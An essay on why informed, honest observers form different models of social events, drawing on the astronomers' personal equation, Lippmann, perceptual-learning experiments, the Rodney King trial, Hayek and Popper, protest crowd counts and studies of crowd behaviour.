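# Why observers of the same events form different models of society

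## The claim that accounts of society depend on who is watching

People who watch the same market, election or protest movement often give different accounts of what happened and why. The usual explanation is that some of them are ill-informed or partisan. Another explanation, from epistemology (the study of knowledge), is based on how people learn to observe and how little of a society each of them can see. On this view, disagreement about society is normal, even among informed and honest people.

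Astronomy offers an unusually well-measured case of observers who differed. Eighteenth-century astronomers timed a star by watching it drift across five vertical wires in the telescope while counting the beats of a clock that ticked once a second. For each wire, they noted how far away the star was at the beat before it crossed and at the beat after, then converted the two distances into a fraction of a second. Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal at Greenwich, believed the method was accurate to about a tenth of a second. In January 1796 he dismissed his assistant, David Kinnebrook, whose times ran 0.8 seconds later than Maskelyne's. Mollon and Perkins (1996) explain in *Errors of judgement at Greenwich in 1796* that the error seemed serious because the Greenwich clock depended on these judgements and estimates of longitude depended on the clock.

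Maskelyne assumed that his assistant, Kinnebrook, was at fault. Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel, an astronomer at Königsberg in Prussia, concluded instead that the difference was involuntary, because Kinnebrook must have wanted to bring his times into line and could not. Bessel began to compare himself with other practised observers. *Constant differences* (Hoffmann, 2007) quotes his results from a letter of May 1823. Struve recorded the same kind of event 0.80 seconds later than Bessel did, Walbeck 1.02 seconds later and Argelander 1.22 seconds later, although astronomers usually felt sure of their times to within one or two tenths of a second. Bessel had written in 1819 that he had worked hard to acquire a practice free of this error, but by July 1823 he was telling Struve that he could not say which of them observed correctly. Astronomers came to call such differences the "personal equation".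 Simon Schaffer's *Astronomers Mark Time* (1988) traces this history.

Astronomers never agreed on why observers timed the same star differently. Adolph Hirsch, at Neuchâtel in Switzerland, blamed the nervous system, while Charles Wolf, in Paris, thought that discipline and education could remove the part of the error that varied. *Exit the Frog, Enter the Human* (Canales, 2001) describes how astronomers could still correct for these differences. Two astronomers measuring the difference in longitude between their observatories could change places so that their errors cancelled out. They could also share a star, with one man timing it across the first ten wires and the other across the last ten, and then reverse the order. Hirsch also had an instrument maker build an artificial star, which he used to try to measure an observer's absolute error as well as his difference from a colleague. The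 corrections were imperfect because an observer's error drifted with fatigue.

The astronomers' remedies worked because the observers had a common standard. They agreed on what they were timing, reported it in seconds, and could do it again the next night. Observers of a market crash have some of this, since the prices are on record and nobody disputes how far they fell. They disagree about why prices fell, and these remedies cannot settle that. Because the crash happens only once, a banker and a trade unionist cannot change places and watch it again. A laboratory can stage a small market, but it cannot stage that crash with a known cause and measure how far off each of their explanations is.

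### Four premises and a conclusion

The banker and the unionist each bring a model to the crash. A model is a simplified picture of how something works, explicit or not, that a person uses to explain and predict it. A crash is part of a social process, which is made up of many people's actions over time.

1. What an observer notices depends on training.
2. Social processes reach any one observer only in fragments, so each observer has to build a model of the whole.
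3. The fragments fit more than one model.
4. Feedback, meaning information that shows an observer soon and clearly whether a judgement was right, is usually too weak to pick one of them.

As a result, observers' models differ more for social processes than for tangible things, informed and sincere people can keep disagreeing, and a single account doesn't show all of its uncertainty.

Training here means any lasting practice that changes what a person notices and can tell apart, which psychologists study as perceptual learning. Training alone does not turn a difference in noticing into a lasting difference in belief; that also takes the other premises. The astronomers noticed different things but still arrived at usable times, because the star crossed the wire in plain view and they could check one another. If the fragments of a crash fitted only one model, the banker and the unionist could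 pool their notes and converge. If feedback were strong, they might begin far apart, but one of them would soon have to change their model. If training made no difference, everyone might settle on the same model, even though the evidence would still fit its rivals.

The argument depends heavily on two words, "usually" in the premise about feedback and "more" in the conclusion. Both express empirical claims, which only evidence from particular social processes can support. The argument also does not imply that every account is as good as every other, since fragments that fit two models may rule out many others.

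### Lippmann and the brawl at Göttingen

The best-known early version comes from the American journalist Walter Lippmann's *Public Opinion* (1922). It opens with an island where a few English, French and German people were living in 1914. A mail steamer called every sixty days. When it came in mid-September, the islanders learned that the English and French among them had been enemies of the Germans for over six weeks, while all of them had behaved as friends. They had acted on the pictures in their heads, and Lippmann thinks everyone does so in public affairs. The real environment is too large and changes too fast to know directly, so people who have to act in it must first rebuild it "on a simpler model". He calls the result a pseudo-environment. People respond to this simplified picture, but their actions have consequences in the real environment. Lippmann also calls these pictures fictions,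 a term that for him includes scientists' schematic models and does not mean lies.

The islanders lacked news until the steamer brought it. Lippmann makes a bolder claim about people who already have the news, that "we define first and then see". He borrows an example from the philosopher John Dewey, in which a layman and a chemist have learned to notice different features of the same piece of metal. The layman would probably describe a metal as hard, glossy, heavy for its size and able to bend under a hammer without breaking. The chemist might ignore all of that and call it an element that combines with oxygen to form a base.

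Lippmann cites as evidence an experiment at a scientific meeting in Göttingen. A clown burst into the hall, followed by a Black man carrying a revolver. They shouted and fought, a shot went off, and both left less than twenty seconds after the scene began. The president asked the members to write down what they had seen, saying the matter was sure to come before the courts. Only he knew that the performers had rehearsed every move and that there were photographs of the scene. Forty people handed in reports.

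Lippmann had the figures at third hand, in a version that calls the witnesses' omissions "mistakes", and he concludes that a majority of the witnesses saw a scene that had not taken place. An earlier and fuller account, in *On the Witness Stand* by the psychologist Münsterberg (1908), counts omissions and false statements separately. Of the forty reports, one left out less than 20 per cent of the characteristic acts, fourteen left out 20 to 40 per cent, twelve left out 40 to 50 per cent, and thirteen left out more than half. Six reports contained no false statements. In twenty-four, up to a tenth of the statements were false, and in the remaining ten the share was higher. This was a poor result for an audience of jurists, psychologists and physicians, but their errors were mostly omissions.

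The brawl shows that people can disagree even about tangible events. Witnesses said the man with the revolver wore a red, brown or striped suit, when he was wearing white trousers and a black jacket, and their estimates of how long the brawl lasted ranged from a few seconds to several minutes. But photographs of the brawl could settle these disagreements, and a crash has no equivalent. The comparison between tangible things and social processes therefore has to rest mainly on how well observers can correct their differences, and less on how large those differences are at the start. The experiment shows almost nothing about the effect of training, because Münsterberg doesn't separate the jurists' reports from the physicians', and written reports test memory as much as sight.

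Lippmann thought that perception was only part of the explanation. In September 1919 some US senators read in the *Washington Post* that American marines had landed on the Dalmatian coast under British orders. Republicans who opposed the League of Nations were indignant, and the Democratic leader defended the landing as legal. By then both sides were treating the story as true, although they were debating a resolution to find out whether it was. A few days later an official report established that the marines had landed at the request of the Italian government. Lippmann argues that the senators believed the fiction because they badly needed it. His book offers this explanation, based on loyalty, alongside the one based on limited vision and does not clearly separate the two.

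Scott Alexander's essay "Different Worlds" (2017) is a recent informal version of the claim. Alexander, a psychiatrist, had trained in the same programme as a colleague, under the same teachers and with the same types of patient. Her patients regularly broke down in tears, while his calmly analysed their problems. He suggests that people read ambiguous behaviour differently, fall into different company, and bring out different behaviour in others. Only the first of these explanations belongs to the four-premise argument. Two observers who have met different people, or brought out different behaviour in similar people, may both be reporting correctly on what they saw.

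### Four reasons why two accounts may differ

Alexander's case shows how easily people confuse separate causes of disagreement. At least four are worth distinguishing, because what would settle one kind of disagreement would not help settle another.

| What differs | Example after a market crash | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Information | One person has read the failed bank's accounts and the other has not | Share the accounts and see whether the two converge |
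| Models | Both have read them; one sees a panic, the other a late correction of inflated prices | Ask each what will happen next, and what would have happened otherwise |
| Values | Both expect a rescue to save jobs and cost taxpayers money; only one thinks it worth the price | See whether they agree on every forecast and still disagree on what to do |
| Sincerity | One blames the government in public but does not believe it | Reward accurate answers |

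In *Right and Left Are Seeing Two Different Worlds* (Persuasion, 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams reports that partisans disagree about facts much less when researchers pay them for accurate answers and let them say "don't know". Some of the apparent disagreement is therefore people cheering for their own side rather than saying what they believe. He argues that the rest is mostly a difference of interpretation, and illustrates this with the murder of Henry Nowak, an eighteen-year-old British student. Police handcuffed Nowak as he lay dying of stab wounds, after his attacker's family had accused him of a racial assault. Body-camera footage left little doubt about what happened. Commentators on the populist right took the events as proof that British institutions treat white people worse than minorities, while liberals and progressives mostly saw an isolated tragedy. By contrast, when a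 policeman killed George Floyd in Minneapolis in 2020, liberals saw a pattern and conservatives focused on the particulars of the case.

The case shows that people can form different models from the same facts, but it does not show where those models came from. Training alone does not easily explain the swap between the two cases, since each camp found a pattern where the pattern suited it. Williams himself says that people are drawn to interpretations that flatter their allies.

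*Post-Truth and the Epistemological Crisis* (2023) traces part of the bitterness of current politics to the belief that reality is plain to see, either to common sense or to experts. People who believe this tend to mistake sincere disagreement for bad faith, because they don't see how an honest person could have the same facts and form a different model.

### Bias and between-observer variance

Bias is error in a consistent direction, and averaging over observers who share it does not remove it. Between-observer variance is how much observers' accounts or estimates of the same thing differ. Suppose turnstiles count 10,000 people at a rally, and two groups of four observers estimate the size of the crowd by eye.

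| | Estimates | Average | Bias | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6,000; 8,000; 12,000; 14,000 | 10,000 | 0 | about 3,160 |
| Group B | 12,900; 13,000; 13,000; 13,100 | 13,000 | +3,000 | about 70 |

The average squared error of a group's members equals the square of the bias plus the variance, which is the square of the spread. This is 0 plus 10 million for group A and 9 million plus 5,000 for group B, so individual members of both groups are typically off by about 3,000 people. Averaging the estimates removes group A's error but leaves group B's almost unchanged. Without the turnstile count, however, group B would look much more reliable because its members agree.

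In an 1820 paper quoted by Hoffmann, Bessel wrote that the scatter among observations shows the size of their chance errors, but that the size of their constant errors can't be inferred from it. Kinnebrook's record shows why the two need separate treatment. His times were late by Maskelyne's reckoning, and he had also begun to round most of them to the whole second. Mollon and Perkins put the typical scatter of his readings at 0.46 seconds shortly before his dismissal, compared with 0.27 for Maskelyne in 1794. Kinnebrook was therefore the less consistent observer, but this doesn't show that Maskelyne's times were correct, and no outside measure of the true times survives.

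The witnesses at Göttingen made both scattered and shared errors. They gave different colours for the suit, but most made the same mistake about the hat. The man with the revolver was bareheaded, and by Münsterberg's account only four of the forty noticed. The others gave him a derby, a high hat or something else, so a majority vote would have wrongly concluded that he wore a hat.

Most social processes have no independent record, such as a turnstile count, against which to check observers' accounts. Researchers can still measure how much accounts vary by asking more observers. Many-analysts studies do this for research by having independent analysts answer the same question with the same data. Comparing accounts does not reveal a bias that all the observers share, and someone who hears only one account learns about neither the variance nor the bias. A reader whose newspaper printed the figure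 of 14,000 cannot tell that another observer, just as careful, would have said 6,000.

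## How training changes what an observer notices

The first premise is that what an observer notices depends on training. Few people would deny this of a birdwatcher or a piano tuner, but it is less obvious for someone watching an arrest or a falling market. It is also less obvious that training changes what such a person sees, as well as how they interpret it afterwards.

The usual definition of perceptual learning comes from the psychologist Eleanor Gibson, who in 1963 described it as any relatively permanent and consistent change in how someone perceives a set of stimuli after practice or experience with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Learning* lists several similar things that fall outside this definition. Someone who stares at a waterfall for a minute will then see nearby rocks drift, but the effect lasts only fifteen to thirty seconds, which is too brief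 to be relatively permanent. A concertgoer who finds out that the movement playing is a scherzo has learned a fact, but the music may sound the same as before.

Directing someone's attention is different from training them. A spectator whose friend tells her to watch the goalkeeper will notice more about the goalkeeper for the rest of the match, but she has undergone something like training only if the habit lasts without prompting. Inference is also different from training. A man who sees a wet street and concludes that it rained could state the steps of his reasoning if asked.

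### What practice does to perception

*Perceptual Learning* (Goldstone, 1998) reviews the laboratory evidence and sorts it by mechanism. One mechanism is a lasting change in how much weight a person gives to different features. In one of Goldstone's experiments, people learned to sort squares by one property and ignore another. Afterwards they were better at telling squares apart on the property they had used, especially near the boundary between the two categories. Such shifts are only partly voluntary. After people were trained to search for certain letters, those letters kept catching their attention even when they were asked to ignore them.

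Practice can also separate things that once seemed identical. Researchers have taught Japanese speakers to hear the difference between the English sounds *r* and *l*, which Japanese does not use. The skill apparently carried over to new words and voices only when learners heard natural words from many speakers and were corrected immediately after each answer. The opposite process, which psychologists call unitization, fuses parts into a single unit, so a practised reader takes in a printed word whole rather than letter by letter.

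Goldstone adds a fourth mechanism, imprinting, in which exposure to particular examples makes similar ones easier to process. Doctors diagnose a skin disorder more easily when it resembles a case they have already seen, even if the resemblance has nothing to do with the disease. Two doctors who learned from the same textbook but treated different patients could therefore diagnose the same rash differently.

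Much of this learning is narrow. Practice at spotting a tiny offset between horizontal lines often doesn't help people spot one between vertical lines. Bird experts can identify the kind of bird in a photograph as quickly as they can tell that it is a bird, but they perform like novices with photographs of dogs. Because much of the learning is this specific, people with different training notice different things, rather than trained observers simply noticing more than untrained ones.

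### Chess positions, chest X-rays and day-old chicks

The best-known experiment on trained perception tested only one chess master, one strong amateur and one beginner. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) gave each player five seconds to look at a position from the middle of a real game, with about 25 pieces on the board, and then asked them to rebuild it from memory. On average the master put about sixteen pieces on the right squares, the amateur eight and the beginner four.

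As a control, Chase and Simon took other real positions, scattered the same pieces over the board at random, and repeated the test. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. The master's advantage had come from recognising familiar groups of pieces, which Chase and Simon called chunks, rather than from a better memory for objects on a board. If short-term memory holds about five chunks, a player who remembers twenty pieces must be storing four or five in each.

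The sample was only three players, and the master did worse than those in earlier Dutch experiments, who had put back 23 or 24 pieces out of 25. He complained that some positions looked "unreasonable" and that others came from the middle of an exchange. With quieter positions from a book of chess puzzles, his score rose from 62 to 81 per cent. A later replication, *Expert Chess Memory*, supported the existence of chunks and found much larger ones among its masters. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, later research weakened the control result a little by finding that masters do slightly better than weaker players even on random boards.

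Training can also make people worse at retaining some details. Goldstone cites a 1988 study by Myles-Worsley and colleagues of memory for chest X-rays. The more expertise people had in radiology, the better they remembered abnormal X-rays and the worse they remembered normal ones. Experts probably learn which shadows matter and stop noticing the differences between healthy chests. This is efficient in a hospital, but it would make a novice a better source of information about those differences.

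The third experiment suggests that trained perception can depend largely on a simple cue. Hatcheries want to separate male from female chicks within hours of hatching. After years of practice, professional sexers can sort about a thousand chicks an hour with over 98 per cent accuracy. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) interviewed a man who had sexed 55 million chicks and traced much of the skill to a tiny bead of tissue that bulges in males and is flat or pointed in females. They then asked students and academics with no experience to sort eighteen photographs. One group spent about a minute reading a page that explained where to look and what shape to look for, and its accuracy rose from 60.5 to 84 per cent. The group that tried again without instructions went from 59 to 54 per cent. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, scored 72 per cent on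 the same photographs.

The photographs put the professionals at a disadvantage because many showed rare types, and because a sexer with a live bird can press on the tissue to make its shape clearer. Even so, a minute of instruction taught much of what the trade had left people to learn through months of practice. Some differences in what people notice will therefore disappear once somebody works out the cue and writes it down. It helped that sexing a chick has a right answer, which sexers who disagreed could check by cutting the bird open.

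Instruction also changed which mistakes the novices made. Before it, how hard they found each photograph correlated only weakly with how hard the professionals found it (0.21). Afterwards the correlation was 0.82, higher than the 0.57 between two halves of the professional group. The newly instructed observers agreed with the experts about the easy birds and tended to go wrong on the same difficult ones. Training can thus reduce the variance between observers while leaving them with a shared bias, like the second group of crowd-counters at the rally.

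### The Rodney King video in court

An observer can see all of a chess position or a chick at once. The anthropologist Charles Goodwin studied how trained people look at something larger, an event involving other people. In 1992 four white police officers stood trial for beating Rodney King, an African-American motorist, after a stop for speeding. A man in a nearby apartment had filmed the beating. The prosecution treated the tape as a record that anyone could understand. *Professional Vision* (Goodwin, 1994) describes how the defence told the jury that they could understand it only if they looked at it as police officers would.

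At the trial of the police officers who beat Rodney King, the defense's expert witnesses used a scheme taught at police academies. Officers escalate force if a suspect is aggressive, reduce it if he cooperates, and assess him in between. One expert used this scheme to divide the beating into "ten distinct uses of force", each with its own escalation and assessment. A further blow then counted as the end of a period of de-escalation. The scheme also moved attention from the officers to King, because under it his movements determined whether the next blow was justified.

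Sergeant Charles Duke of the Los Angeles police applied it frame by frame. The prosecutor pointed to a moment when King seemed to be moving into position for handcuffing and one officer was reaching for his cuffs. Duke disagreed that King was cooperating. He pointed to a foot lying flat, a bend starting in one leg and the buttocks starting to rise, which in his view put King back at the beginning of the aggressive range. Defence lawyers also enlarged frames from the tape and laid white outlines over King's body, which made him stand out and left the officers in the background. Goodwin compares this to an archaeologist drawing a line with a trowel around a faint stain in the soil so that others can see where a post once stood.

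The first jury acquitted the officers. At a second trial, prosecutors used the same tape but offered a different interpretation of it. They argued that King's leg had jerked because muscles do that after a blow from a metal club, and that the officers standing around looked as if they were watching a beating rather than ready to subdue a dangerous suspect. The second jury convicted two of the four officers.

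Goodwin's account shows in detail how a trained witness can turn an ambiguous movement into evidence. It is weaker evidence that the jurors' perception changed, because nobody tested what they saw and the two trials had different juries as well as different arguments. One juror from the first trial attributed the acquittal to the judge's instruction that if an event had two reasonable explanations, jurors had to choose the one that pointed to innocence. A juror could have followed that rule while seeing exactly what the prosecutor saw. The experts also testified only for the defence, so their testimony cannot be used to separate what police training had taught them from what the defence needed.

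The case still differs from the staged brawl at Göttingen, where photographs could settle the colour of a man's suit. The jury could replay the recording and see that a leg moved, but the recording could not show whether the movement was a threat.

Goodwin also studied an archaeological field school, where students recorded the colour of soil by holding a wet sample against a standard chart. Two students using the same dirt and chart could disagree, partly because the chart was glossy and the dirt was not, and partly because many samples fell between two colours on the chart. The form had room for only one colour code, so later readers could not tell that the students had been unsure.

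In *Political and Perceptual Differences*, a post on the Brains Blog, the philosopher Kevin Connolly extends the idea to political commentary. He discusses a short clip of Heather Nauert, a nominee for US ambassador to the United Nations, speaking about relations with Germany. *The Washington Post* reported that she had cited the D-Day invasion as an example of the countries' strong relationship. The columnist Bret Stephens objected that she had also mentioned the Marshall Plan and had brought up D-Day only as a contrast. Connolly suggests that both may have watched honestly and carefully but attended to different parts of the clip because of habits formed by past experience. He allows that one of them may instead have been careless or insincere. His evidence for learned attention comes from athletes, such as soccer defenders who watch an opponent's hips, and he says nobody has explored the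 effect of cable news or social media on whole audiences.

### Communities that train their members to see

Ludwik Fleck, a Polish bacteriologist, had already argued in *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact* (1935) that groups train perception. He called a group of people who exchange ideas a "thought collective" and said that its members acquire a readiness to perceive in a certain direction. Newcomers to a laboratory see a confusion of shapes under the microscope. After enough practice among colleagues, they see a bacterium at once but find it hard to see anything that contradicts that form. The radiologists' poor memory for normal X-rays fits Fleck's view that training makes some things easier to notice and others harder. If he is right, colleagues should agree with one another more than with outsiders, and should overlook many of the same things.

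Two later writers made a similar claim about scientific theories. Norwood Russell Hanson, in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn together. Tycho believed that the Sun circled the Earth, while Kepler believed that the Earth turned. Hanson argued that in one important sense they did not see the same thing, and he called observation "theory-laden". Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), argued that scientists on either side of a revolution see different things when they look in the same direction from the same place.

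The milder version of theory-ladenness is that a theory affects what terms such as "sunrise" or "escalation" mean, so a report that uses them already assumes part of the theory, as in the King trial. The stronger version is that the theory alters the visual experience itself. Either version makes disputes harder to settle, because rival theories may shape the observations meant to decide between them. The philosopher Dustin Stokes replies that science does not depend on any one person's observations, because researchers check one another against shared standards. The astronomers who timed stars could do this even though each of them made biased observations.

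### Whether belief alters perception

By the 2010s many psychologists thought they had evidence for the stronger version, but Firestone and Scholl dispute this in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016). They counted more than 175 papers published since 1995 that reported effects of beliefs, desires, emotions or actions on what people see, and they argue that none provides compelling evidence that thought changes perception. The reported effects include hills looking steeper to people wearing a heavy backpack and a room looking darker to people who thought about a past misdeed.

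Their cleverest argument starts from the painter El Greco, whose figures are oddly tall and thin. Some people once explained this by supposing that his eyesight stretched everything he looked at. But it would have stretched the canvas too, and the two distortions would have cancelled out. Firestone and Scholl applied the same reasoning to the darkened room. People in the original study rated the room's brightness with a number, so Firestone and Scholl had people choose a matching patch from a set of greys instead. If guilt made the world look darker, it would darken the patches as well, and the effect should vanish. People still chose darker patches, so the effect could not have been a change in how things looked.

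They name five more flaws:

- Researchers confuse what people see with what they judge on the basis of it.
- Participants guess the purpose of a study and answer to suit it. People who held a wide rod across their bodies reported that a gap looked narrower, but Firestone (2019), in *Précis of "Cognition does not affect perception"*, reports that the effect disappeared when the experimenters told them that the rod was there to help them balance.
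- The pictures differ in simple visual ways. A Black face looked darker than a white face of equal average brightness, but this remained true for people who saw only blurred versions and thought both faces belonged to the same race.
- The effect comes from where people direct their attention.
- The effect comes from memory. People recognised briefly flashed moral words more easily than others, but words such as "law", "crime" and "jail" are related and may simply have brought one another to mind.

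Some of these criticisms apply to the evidence for perceptual learning. The chess experiment measured recall, so it cannot show by itself that the board looked different to the master. In one of Goldstone's experiments, people who had seen mostly red letters judged a violet letter to be redder than it was. This experiment makes the El Greco mistake, because people matched the letter's colour by adjusting a copy of the same letter. Goldstone also describes studies that are harder to dismiss, in which practice at distinguishing directions of motion changed the brain's electrical response within a tenth of a second of the motion appearing, mainly over the area that first processes sight.

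Firestone and Scholl accept that practice can change vision, because repeated input can make the visual system more sensitive to certain features. For example, people more readily see a shape as an object rather than background when its outline is familiar, such as a woman's profile. Turning the outline upside down removes this effect even for people who know what it shows, which suggests that the effect comes from exposure rather than knowledge.

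This is compatible with the view, defended by Connolly and others, that slow learning can change perception even if a momentary belief cannot. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a similar distinction in 1984. Connolly applies it to an example from Susanna Siegel, in which someone who has to cut down only the pines in a mixed wood finds after some months that pines look different. He argues that months of practice have taught her to attend to the features that distinguish pines, so her new concept of a pine need not be altering her vision.

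Philosophers still disagree about how much belief contributes to slow learning. In the 2024 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Learning*, Connolly and Adrienne Prettyman report Zoe Jenkin's argument that chess players learn to group pieces partly because they know the rules and understand strategy. But Burnston (2021) argues that beliefs can start the learning but not guide it from within, because instructions can only call on abilities the learner already has. This dispute matters little for the first premise, because a police academy that teaches recruits to watch a suspect's legs will change what they notice whether the change comes from the doctrine or the drill.

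### Seeing a pattern or judging quickly

A trader who glances at a screen and says she can see that the selling is nearly over may be describing something she perceives, or a judgement she makes too quickly to notice. The same is true of an organiser who walks into a meeting and says he can see that it is about to split.

Asking them cannot settle which it is. Horsey (2002) points out in *The art of chicken sexing* that expert chick sexers often claim to have no idea how they decide; they look, and see a male or a female. Chase and Simon thought that a chess master who says he "sees" the right move is using the word correctly, because years of practice have turned slow reasoning into fast perception. But when the philosopher Paul Churchland made a similar claim, that people who know music theory hear structure that others miss, Fodor answered that they may hear the same sounds as everyone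 else and simply form different beliefs about them.

A version of the random-board control would help. Researchers could show traders and novices real price charts for a few seconds, along with charts that contain the same movements in shuffled order. If the traders remembered the real charts better than the novices did, but not the shuffled ones, they would have learned patterns that exist in real charts. The test would still not show whether they perceived the charts differently or only remembered them better. If the traders had no advantage on the real charts, either they had not learned the patterns or there were none to learn, since price charts may lack the kind of structure that chess positions get from players following rules and trying to win.

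If the trader literally sees the pattern, the premise holds in its strongest form, and arguing with her may change little, since illusions persist even in people who know about them. If she only judges quickly, a weaker form still holds, in which training determines which features she picks out and how she classifies them. This is enough for the larger argument, because a trader and a trade unionist who pick out different features of a crash will build their models from different information. Whether either of them is right depends on the feedback they learned from.

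Neither answer is enough to extend the chess result to a market or a social movement. Even for laboratory stimuli, many models of how the brain learns to perceive explain simple patterns but not complex ones, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The chess master could also see the entire board, while the trader sees only a screen of prices and the organiser only one room of people.

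## Mass movements and other processes that no one can see whole

The second premise of the argument is that large social processes are intangible, meaning that no one observer can perceive the whole. People know them only through parts, such as a meeting, and indicators, such as a turnout figure. For example, one organiser may spend a year in a protest movement and attend forty meetings and a few marches, while an organiser in another city attends forty different meetings.

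### Hayek and Popper on social wholes

The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek thought the problem was more basic than a limited view of events. In *The Facts of the Social Sciences* (1943), he argued that a chemist cannot tell by analysing a metal disc that it is a coin, or by analysing a powder that it is a medicine and not a cosmetic. The disc is a coin because people accept it as payment. Anyone who studies society therefore has to classify objects and actions by what people believe and intend. Nobody can see beliefs and intentions, and Hayek thought we infer them by assuming that other minds are like our own.

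Wars, markets and states each consist of many people's actions and the relations between them, and somebody has to decide which actions belong together. Hayek asked whether a man ploughing his field just beyond the end of Napoleon's line was part of the Battle of Waterloo, and whether a nobleman who dropped his snuffbox on hearing that the Bastille had fallen was part of the French Revolution. The answers depend on what one takes the battle or the revolution to be, which is already a small theory. Knowing where and when each man acted is not enough. In a passage that the Mises Institute's *The Methodology of the Austrian School Economists* reproduces, Hayek writes that we single out "so-called wholes" only through a "systematic fitting together" of their elements.

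Hayek's *The Counter-Revolution of Science* describes how a footpath forms in wild country. Each traveller looks for the easiest way through. The first few trample the undergrowth a little, which makes their route slightly easier for the next person, and after some years there is a footpath. Nobody planned it or watched it form, but someone who knows why people walk where they do can still piece together how it came about.

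The philosopher Karl Popper reached a similar view in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). In a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2014) reproduces, he wrote that most objects of social science are "abstract objects; they are theoretical constructions". He counted even a war or an army as abstract, though the people killed and the men and women in uniform are concrete. But he described the need to think before observing as "even more obvious" in the social sciences than in the natural sciences, so the difference between them is one of degree. Hayek had drawn a sharper line between the two in the 1940s.

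Statistical indicators also give only a partial view of these processes. An unemployment rate covers a whole country, which no single observer can see, but it reflects only what the survey measured. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek said that the circumstances that determine what happens in a market "will hardly ever be fully known or measurable", and that social scientists often treat factors as important because they happen to be measurable.

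### Unseen but not invented

Realists about society deny that a process must be made up because it is a theoretical construction. A depositor who has never heard of a bank run can lose her savings in one. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim treated this power to constrain people, whatever they know or want, as the mark of a social fact. He wrote in 1895 that nothing stops a manufacturer from using the methods of the previous century, but that a manufacturer who does so will be ruined. The British philosopher Roy Bhaskar later argued that the power to make a difference is enough to justify calling something real. Physicists accept magnetic fields, which are also invisible, on that basis.

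A recession can happen without anyone having the idea of one. It needs people who buy and sell, but economies shrank long before anyone kept national accounts. Hayek's coin might seem to count against the realists because there would be no money if everyone stopped believing in it, but recessions do not depend on belief in this way.

Realism about social wholes does not imply, however, that every whole people name exists. In 1976 the sociologist Mark Fishman was studying a television newsroom in New York when the city's news organisations began to report a wave of crimes against the elderly. Journalists had assembled the wave from separate incidents, and police figures showed no special surge in such crimes. The reports still frightened people, even though it was doubtful that there was a wave.

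Hayek and the realists can both be right about a lot. The effects of a process show that it exists and can refute a bad account of it, but they do not show where it begins and ends or what kind of process it is. When a government falls after a year of protest, that outcome is compatible with a religious revival, an economic revolt or a loss of nerve in the army. The premise requires only that the effects leave these questions open, and mass movements give several ways to test it.

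### Counting a crowd

Even the size of a crowd is hard to judge from within it. The standard method is usually credited to Herbert Jacobs, a journalism lecturer at Berkeley in the 1960s, who could see student protests from his office window. Counters measure the area the crowd covers, estimate how many people stand on each square metre, and multiply. A plaza of 20,000 square metres holds 20,000 people at one per square metre, which leaves them room to stroll about, and 80,000 at four per square metre, which packs them tightly together. Someone near the stage and someone at the back would report different densities, and both could be right about where they stood.

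An aerial photograph fixes that, but only for the moment it is taken. If people come and go at a steady rate, total attendance is roughly the number present at any one time, multiplied by the length of the event and divided by the average stay. At a six-hour rally with 40,000 people present at any one time, total attendance is 40,000 if everyone stays throughout, but 120,000 if the average stay is two hours. When the uncertainty about density is included, total attendance for the same full square could be anywhere from 20,000 to 240,000.

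Counters at a fixed point on a march can count people as they pass, but they miss everyone who joins after that point or leaves before it. A second counting point helps if counters there also ask a sample of marchers whether they passed the first. If 30,000 people pass the first point and 35,000 pass the second, and 60 per cent of the sample say they passed both, then an estimated 21,000 people were counted twice and the total is about 44,000, excluding anyone who passed neither point.

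Actual counts differ by about as much as this arithmetic suggests. After the march in Hong Kong on 1 July 2019, the organisers announced a turnout of 550,000 and the police 190,000. Academics who fixed cameras to footbridges along the route and counted the marchers with software arrived at 265,000. In Belgrade on 15 March 2025, at the largest of the protests that followed the deadly collapse of a railway station canopy, Serbia's interior ministry counted 107,000 people. The Archive of Public Gatherings, an independent monitoring group, estimated between 275,000 and 325,000 and thought the true number might be higher.

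Part of the Hong Kong gap comes from different definitions. The police gave the number present at the busiest moment, while the academics tried to count everyone who marched, so the two lower figures are compatible. The organisers' figure is hard to reconcile with either. Organisers gain from a large number and governments from a small one, but we cannot tell from the figures alone whether they differ because of those motives or because of an honest difference in method. The parties could settle most of the dispute if they agreed on what to count and shared their photographs.

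### Le Bon's crowd and Reicher's

*The Crowd* (1895), by the French physician and writer Gustave Le Bon, is still the most influential description of crowds. Le Bon argued that a person who joins a crowd loses his conscious personality, picks up the feelings of those around him as if by contagion, and becomes as suggestible as someone under hypnosis. Merely joining, in his view, makes a person much less civilised. Le Bon described crowds from outside and at a great distance. He had lived through the Paris Commune of 1871, whose crowds appalled him, and he took many of his examples from historians who were hostile to the French Revolution.

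On 2 April 1980, police raided a café in St Pauls, a poor and ethnically mixed district of Bristol. A crowd attacked them, and after some hours of fighting the police withdrew from the district. The social psychologist Stephen Reicher collected accounts from people who had been in the crowd and compared them with press reports, official statements and photographs. People had stoned the police and burned their cars, but when someone broke the window of a bus, others in the crowd called it idiotic and nobody joined in. Some people in the crowd directed traffic, and the crowd stopped chasing the police at the edge of St Pauls.

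Contagion does not explain why one kind of stone-throwing spread and the other did not. Reicher argued that people in a crowd shift from a personal identity to a shared one, rather than losing their identity, and that the shared identity has its own rules. The participants he spoke to saw themselves as the St Pauls community driving out an intruder. They had good reason to describe the evening as principled, so their word alone would be weak evidence. But the records of where the crowd stopped and what it damaged fit their description better than Le Bon's. Because Le Bon made a claim about crowds in general, a single well-documented exception considerably weakens it.

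Police officers see the crowd from a third position, facing it. *Crowd action as intergroup process* (1998), based on interviews with 26 officers, found that they regarded all crowds as potentially dangerous and, once trouble started, everyone in the crowd as equally dangerous. This view came partly from ideology and partly from tactics, because police methods against disorder make it very hard to tell individuals or groups in a crowd apart. Officers then treat the crowd as a single mass, which can escalate the conflict. A false model can thus help produce evidence that seems to support it. When officers charge a mixed crowd, it may unite against them, and they will remember their view of it as correct.

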